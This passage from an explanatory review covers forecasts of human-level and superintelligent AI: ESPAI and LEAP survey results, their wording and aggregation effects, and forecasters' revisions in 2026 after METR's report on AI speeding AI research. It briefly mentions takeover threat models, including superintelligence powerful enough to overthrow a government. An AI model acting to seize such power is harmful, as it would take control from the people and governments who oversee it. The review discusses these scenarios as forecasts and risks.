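### Surveys in 2018 and 2019

Two other groups surveyed AI researchers between the first and second ESPAI. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that within 25 years, or by about 2043, AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the last few tasks, as ESPAI's HLMI does. People at the one conference specifically about human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

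In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors from the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML to take the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*. A fifth responded, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of it by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also applied their method of combining forecasts to the 2016 ESPAI answers and got 2058. The two dates are almost the same, even though the 2019 definition was easier to meet, requiring machines to do just over 90% of tasks. Either the easier definition made little difference to how people answered, or researchers in 2019 expected somewhat slower progress than those in 2016.

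Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave a date 17 years earlier for a similar share of tasks. The respondents were asked about AI that could automate the work, but not necessarily do it better than the median worker, and some had a particular interest in human-level AI. Both differences would tend to make the date earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, to see whether they had changed their minds. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave answers about HLMI that could be matched with their earlier ones. These people received the original ESPAI definition. Over the three years, their aggregate 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that researchers were bringing their forecasts forward in those years.

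The same survey's forecasts for narrower tasks moved in the opposite direction, with researchers in 2019 giving earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 tasks. The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, became 29 years earlier. The dates moved earlier even though the 2019 survey set a harder test. It counted a task only once someone had done it and made the result public, while the 2016 survey counted a task once a leading laboratory could do it.

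Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between researchers' forecasts for human-level AI and their forecasts for particular tasks. The two should be correlated if researchers based their dates for human-level AI on the progress they expected on those tasks. Each person gave dates for only three tasks, so the study could have missed a weak correlation, but it seems likely that many respondents answered the question about human-level AI from a general impression of the field.

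### Why the forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were about 14 months apart, but between them the forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 times as far as it had in the previous six years. Grace and colleagues tested how much the expected wait had changed among respondents who estimated how many years it would take to reach set probabilities of HLMI. They used averages that leave out the most extreme answers.

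| Milestone | Change in expected wait for a 50% chance, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years shorter | 7.6 to 17.4 years shorter |
| FAOL | 37.5 years shorter | 13.1 to 62.0 years shorter |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years shorter | 8.6 to 35.1 years shorter |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years shorter | 0.3 to 11.6 years shorter |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years shorter | 1.0 to 5.9 years shorter |
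| Truck driver | 0.1 years longer | 2.4 years shorter to 2.7 years longer |
| Writing a bestseller | 6.1 years shorter | 2.4 to 9.7 years shorter |
| Proving publishable theorems | 0.1 years longer | 7.2 years shorter to 7.4 years longer |

The time that passed between the surveys accounts for about a year of any shortening. The shift for HLMI is still far too large to be explained by chance differences in who responded from the same population. The shift for FAOL is also unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is very uncertain.

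The change in who was surveyed explains very little of the 13-year difference. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and the 2022 survey only two, NeurIPS and ICML. But in 2023, respondents who had published at either of those two conferences and those who had published only elsewhere gave dates for HLMI that differed by only about three months. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions in 2023, but it is hard to see how this could explain the difference.

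The more obvious explanation is the eventful year in between, which Grace and colleagues say included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and the first moves by governments to regulate it. They do not claim that any of these events caused the shift, and they did not ask respondents why they held their views.

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT played a part. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, seven had a significantly shorter predicted wait in 2023, and none had a significantly longer one. Five of the seven involve language: translating speech, transcribing it, writing a bestseller, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. One or two of the seven results could be flukes, since 32 tests usually produce some by chance.

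However, forecasts for individual tasks moved far less than those for HLMI. Their 50% dates came forward by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The share of researchers who said progress in their own area had sped up during their time there also changed little, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023. A researcher who had seen ChatGPT might have kept roughly the same dates for folding laundry or playing a video game, but become much more willing to believe that a single kind of system could eventually do everything. The open letters may have had a similar effect by making it more respectable to expect human-level AI soon.

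### What respondents expected after HLMI

ESPAI also asks what would happen once HLMI exists. In 2023 each respondent received one of three questions about this, and around 300 people answered each question. The first asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up further progress, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. Of those who answered, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

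The second question was how likely machine intelligence would be to speed up technological progress dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. The third question was about machines vastly better than people at all professions, and the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. According to Grace and colleagues, only the 60% median had changed since 2016, when it was 50%. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a higher median for 30 years, partly because its sample included AGI enthusiasts.

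Combining ESPAI's answers on superintelligence with its HLMI date gives a rough estimate of when superintelligence might arrive. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and superintelligence has a 60% chance of following within 30 years whenever HLMI arrives, then the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The actual chance would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and lead to superintelligence before 2077.

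## How much do the answers depend on wording and statistics?

AI Impacts reports a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive by 2047. That date depends on who replied to the survey, how the organisers worded the question, how they turned each person's answers into a curve and how they combined the curves. Different wording can move the date by decades, while different statistical methods move it surprisingly little but greatly change the rest of the forecast.

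### From individual answers to a group date

AI Impacts first removes unusable answers, such as probabilities that are lower for later years. In 2023 it removed fewer than 8% of the 17,793 answers about timing that Grace and colleagues collected. It kept answers of "never" and counted them as a wait of 100 million years.

The next step is to fit a curve to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose that three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, answer a survey in 2025, and that their 50% dates are 2030, 2045 and 2150. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the simplest member of the gamma family fits all their answers:

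F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Here t is the number of years since the survey, and m is the value of t at which the person puts the chance at 50%, which is 5 for Anna, 20 for Ben and 125 for Clara. The table shows their answers, the probabilities their curves give for four other years, and two ways of combining the three forecasts.

| | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | By 2030 | By 2045 | By 2075 | By 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
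| Anna | 2026, 2030, 2042 | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 2028, 2045, 2091 | 16% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Clara | 2044, 2150, 2440 | 3% | 10% | 24% | 43% |
| Average curve | | 23% | 51% | 69% | 80% |
| Median curve | | 16% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

The average curve crosses 50% in about 2044, when the three probabilities are 93%, 48% and 10%. The median curve uses the middle probability in each year. In this example that is always Ben's, so the median curve crosses 50% in 2045, only a year later. The gap is much larger at 80%. The median curve reaches that level in 2071 and the average curve in about 2126, more than half a century later.

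If Clara changes her answer to "never", the median curve doesn't change. The average curve crosses 50% about four years later, and it can never rise above 67%, because one of the three people always gives a probability of zero. Unlike the median, which ignores how extreme Clara's view is, the average allows for the possibility that she is right. Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on how seriously one takes her view.

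A third method, averaging the dates, would give 2075 for the original answers, but it gives no date if anyone answers "never". Even among people who answered in years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL in the 2023 ESPAI was about 784,000 years.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI

In the 2024 AI Impacts study of how to process the 2023 answers, Tom Adamczewski tested choices like these. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points in a respondent's forecast. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent saw a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski first replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

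Switching from the average curve to the median curve mattered more. For HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, the median curve started below the average and later rose above it, as in the invented example. The median therefore makes the group look more certain about when the event will happen. Adamczewski preferred the median mainly for convenience and rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

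A single curve can hide disagreement among respondents, as with the FAOL answers. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so very few gave answers close to the average of around 50%.

Adamczewski's most consequential change was to combine the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving the two questions equal weight.

| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
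|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is Adamczewski's recalculation, six years earlier than the published 2116. The 80% date of 2843 is so late because a substantial minority of respondents gave FAOL a low probability even several centuries from now, which lowers the average probability.

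He wants one combined date because readers tend to pick one of the two anyway. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey's preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers of those six articles would not have learned from them that a very similar question produced a date about 70 years later.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

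ESPAI's organisers ask about timing in a fixed-probabilities format, in which respondents give years, and a fixed-years format, in which they give probabilities. People with a settled forecast should give matching answers in both.

In 2023, asking for a year produced earlier forecasts than asking for a probability. The median respondent asked for a year gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median for 20 years was only 30%, and it did not reach 50% until 40 years. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues found a wait of 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second, or dates of about 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them because the survey divided respondents almost equally between the two formats.

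The answers about retail salespeople show the same pattern. The median respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities saw a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. About 85% of those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier. Asking for probabilities by fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke.

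The answers from the two formats differ by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. Even so, the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. The format matters most for comparisons with surveys that did not use both. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their median of 2040 might well have been later if they had asked half their respondents for probabilities.

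The answer format can have a much larger effect when the probabilities are small. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When the question gave the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues cite a difference of nearly the same size for extinction caused by AI, and accept that ESPAI's respondents might be similarly affected, though their training in AI and mathematics may protect them.

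Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, doubts that it does, and replied to this and other criticisms in the AI Impacts answers on methodology in October 2025. She argues that a person who meant 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which can't plausibly stand for tiny ones. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had probably met other examples of rare events, gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

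These are good reasons to think that most respondents meant roughly what they typed, but they don't show that the respondents would have typed the same numbers after reading about lightning. It's also unclear whether the "1 in X" version is more accurate, since a list of very rare events may itself lead respondents to think the right answer is very small.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

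The 69-year gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL is the largest wording effect in ESPAI, if it is one. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so both groups should have held similar views, and the gap must come from the questions.

Besides the definitions, Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who received the FAOL question may therefore have allowed for wars or other disasters. This could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 but FAOL, on Adamczewski's figures, less than 20%. For possible disasters to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to believe there was a more than 60% chance that a disaster would prevent FAOL by that date.

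The other difference is the order of the questions. Just before FAOL, respondents answered a sequence of questions about single occupations. At the end of it, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally put "all occupations" at least that late, while someone who reads only "every task" may not search for the hardest example. But the order can't be the full explanation either, because the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were already later than the one for HLMI, and those came earlier in the sequence. The word "occupation" alone seems to make people give later dates.

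Or respondents may really have seen these as different events. Perhaps they thought that doing a job well takes more than doing each of its tasks well, because someone must decide which task comes next and notice when a plan has gone wrong. But deciding and noticing are also tasks, so a machine that could do "every task" should be able to do them.

The combined date of 2073 is a reasonable compromise between two imperfect measurements if HLMI and FAOL are the same event under two names, but it is not a forecast of either if respondents had different events in mind. Adamczewski treats them as the same event, though he is only moderately confident that combining the answers is an improvement. He acknowledges that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities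 answers, and that anyone who objected to all such mixing would have to report those separately too.

There is a strong case against relying on the exact dates researchers give. Changing the question's format doubled the predicted wait for human-level AI, and replacing "task" with "occupation" nearly quadrupled it. Most researchers probably work out an answer when they see the question rather than recalling a date they already had in mind, and the wording probably influences which considerations they think of.

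However, researchers respond to the same wording in a fairly regular way. In all three surveys, the 50% date for FAOL was more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI, and the fixed-years format always gave later dates than the other format. Both the HLMI and FAOL dates moved earlier in 2023. Changes between surveys that use identical questions are therefore better evidence than any single date.

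### Would the people who did not reply have answered differently?

Participation bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. With a response rate of 15%, the effect could be large. If respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average and everyone else would have said 40%, the average for all the researchers AI Impacts contacted would be about 42%.

A low response rate does not prove bias, and 15% is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%, according to Grace.

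To look for bias directly, Grace and colleagues collected public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

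Most of these characteristics had no significant connection with HLMI forecasts, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and reported where they had studied. If the true share was nearer 46%, as their lower response rate suggests, correcting for it would make the average forecast a little under a year earlier. By this rough calculation, this known imbalance matters far less than the choice between two formats.

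Critics have worried more about a different kind of imbalance, in which people alarmed by AI are keener to take part. Grace gives several reasons to think that this has little effect on the results:

- The invitation did not mention risk, and about 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, of which only the third mentioned extinction.
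- Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the later questions.
- Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.
- Respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole group.

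The last of these is the most persuasive. Someone who can barely remember thinking about a subject probably didn't spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. This is evidence about the risk estimates, but it does not test whether people who expect human-level AI soon were more likely to reply. The completion rate was also much lower in 2022, at 73% of respondents.

None of these checks can reveal the opinions of people who never opened the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link for invitees to say why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent harm they expected such research to cause. Grace accepts that some bias remains, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether a higher response rate would change the answers.

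### LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

Survey results can also be misreported when people lose track of what the question asked. In LEAP's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

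The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made, which is not the same as that chance. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake in November 2025, and the forum writer titotal explained why it mattered in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from the probability of an event, much as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose, adapting one of titotal's examples, that an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is then:

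0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This expert should answer 36%, despite giving rapid progress only a 23% chance. Conversely, an expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would see only about a 4% chance of rapid progress, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is roughly 23%. An expert's answer and own estimate are certain to agree only if the expert thinks that the whole panel will judge correctly.

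Even 36% is the best answer only under some scoring rules. LEAP's rule penalises the square of the error, which rewards people for giving the expected share. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. titotal doubts that many people worked this out during a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave the probability of rapid progress and others a predicted share of the vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

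The institute corrected its report and the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question's wording on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. It added that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that the error doesn't undermine the whole report, but notes that only a handful of the report's 18 questions concern AI progress in general. titotal proposes asking for the probability directly, then adding a question about the panel's votes that the institute can score.

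Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slowest one included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, which might lead people to treat that much progress as the minimum. A member of the institute's team replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come about. That reply settles how to count a forecast of very little progress, but it does not show that the descriptions had no influence on the answers. Testing that would require giving different scenarios to different panellists.

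### Weaknesses that other methods share

Wording affects forecasting websites as well as surveys, because the sites can only settle a question if someone can check the outcome. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, argue that this forces the sites to choose narrower targets than most people mean by AGI, which probably makes their dates earlier.

Mathematical models calculate a date from quantities such as computing power, so their answers depend on which quantities somebody chooses. One influential model compares the computing power available for AI with that of the human brain, and estimates of the brain's power differ by orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues list models with 50% dates that range from 2052 to later than 3000, a far wider spread than wording has produced in ESPAI. Sarma and colleagues add that a single team or person usually builds each model, and that independent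 researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results.

A third approach extends trends in AI's test scores. The tests often become too easy within months. Systems may also have seen the questions during training, so a rising score can reflect preparation for a particular test as well as greater ability.

Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that chip companies planned around. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could similarly attract money and talent that speed its arrival, or prompt regulation that delays it.

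Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of different kinds of evidence, meaning its consistency and independence. They give high ratings to trends in computing power, the scale of investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, but a low rating to predictions of a specific year. Their review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction, but the low rating for specific years fits the results of ESPAI's wording experiments.

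The high rating for the general movement is easier to question. Sarma and colleagues argue that the trend is more convincing because it appears in surveys, forecasting websites and models, which they describe as independent methods. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Model builders read the surveys, and survey respondents see the same new AI systems and headlines. When all of them move their dates forward in the same year, they may be reacting to the same evidence rather than providing independent confirmation.

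## What do forecasting panels and people close to the leading laboratories expect now?

In spring 2026, the median forecast for AGI among LEAP's experts was 2050. By November, several people who follow the leading AI companies closely saw a serious chance of AI better than any human expert within a year or two. The two groups had already been far apart in the spring.

### Who sits on LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the LEAP panel in June 2025 and plans to survey its members monthly until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists and about four fifths of the economists are professors. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy specialists come from organisations as varied as Brookings,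 Epoch AI and AI Now.

The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and their explanations totalled 1.7 million words over the first three waves of questions.

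### When the panel expects AGI

Respondents to Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, estimated how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and must outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, judged by human performance in 2025. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, so AI could meet this definition and still be far too expensive to count as HLMI.

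The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, which makes a 40% chance overall by that year. The same calculation with the quartile years gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median year of 2047.

These products are only approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 60%, 80% and 100%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 90%, 20% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 54%, 16% and 50%, with a median of 50%. If the first and third experts swapped their answers to the second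 question, the medians would still multiply to 40%, but the median overall chance would fall to 30%. Readers would need the individual answers to tell whether a product is too high or too low.

The same wave included a question about METR's time horizon, which measures AI by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks it can complete. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The best model's time horizon was about an hour and a half when the wave opened and just over three hours when it closed. The experts' forecasts therefore put some 20 years between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all office work.

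Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both milestones. In LEAP's first three waves, however, the experts usually expected more progress when the two groups differed.

### How large an effect the panel expects

LEAP measures AI's expected effect on society with the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In Wave 8, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10. That adds up to a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's, up from 63% in the first wave.

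The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the 264 panellists who answered in both years, the average level experts expected rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, while the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The level panellists thought most likely changed more noticeably. The share of these experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% nine months later, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

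The next two waves produced no new date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, held in May and June. The median expert in that wave gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, held in June and July, which asked about benefits.

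Wave 10 also asked experts to suppose that progress is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95, compared with 85 if progress is slow. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI's effect would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. The panel and the heads of AI companies therefore disagree about both when very capable AI will exist and how it would affect the economy.

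Well before the events of 2026, the company heads were predicting much earlier dates than the panel. *Introducing LEAP* collects some of their forecasts. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis estimated five to ten years from August 2025 and thought the lower end possible.

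### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group outside the AI companies, though one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The group became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. That was only the single most likely year, according to a note added in November 2025, although many readers took it as the group's prediction. The authors' medians were somewhat later.

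Since then the group has published frequent revisions, which concern several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

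| When published | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario running from automated programming to superintelligence | During 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | The 2027 scenario, slowed to the pace of progress observed in 2025 | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
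| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for a SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the group's forecasters: a SAR is likely | During 2027 |

The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the dates further unless AI sped up the research.

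By April the forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

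The horizon would have to double a little over ten times to go from one and a half hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, that would take roughly three and a half years, until late 2029. A median of mid-2028 therefore also depends on a judgement that the horizon will start to grow faster, or that the companies' unreleased models are well ahead of the ones METR has measured.

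The largest revision followed METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the past rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect this large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

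They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's contribution to research for each point gained on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
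| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share inputs and much of the crucial evidence comes from one company over a few months. If METR's central estimate is too high, or Anthropic's acceleration proves temporary, several of the dates would move later together. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a smaller speed-up in May, its dates became later. All the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

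### Who changed their minds in autumn 2026

Two weeks after METR's report, the general defence press was covering the change of mood. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by Defense One on 19 November, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, as AI sped up research and risked creating a runaway loop.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of the field's leading researchers, had announced the change a few days earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI had advanced very quickly in areas such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Patel came to think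 it would do the same in AI research. Patel took METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence that this had begun.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Few people with his experience had given such a high chance for so short a period.

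John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, had given a somewhat later date in September. He expected AI to overtake top human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three to four years, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese account of the discussion.

Some people had changed their minds before METR published anything. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, wrote in October 2026 that his projections for the end of the year had been too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many of those who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people have started to treat full superintelligence that year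 as the normal expectation.

Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way. He had published an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, but grew less comfortable with that endorsement. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied how far AI speeds up AI research, while people who forecast late dates mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may require data from the outside world that no amount of AI research can supply quickly. The report gave people who held this view before November no reason to drop it. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration.

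### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Those two dates make the disagreement look larger than it is, because full automation presumably includes physical work and superintelligence need not include it. Kokotajlo was also more cautious in the conversation than in the summary. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected, with some uncertainty, that progress would accelerate sharply afterwards.

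Kokotajlo and Erdil were asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert within about three years. Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil gave 10 to 20%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either figure was high enough to require serious planning. Despite his lower estimate, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

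### Why the groups differ so much

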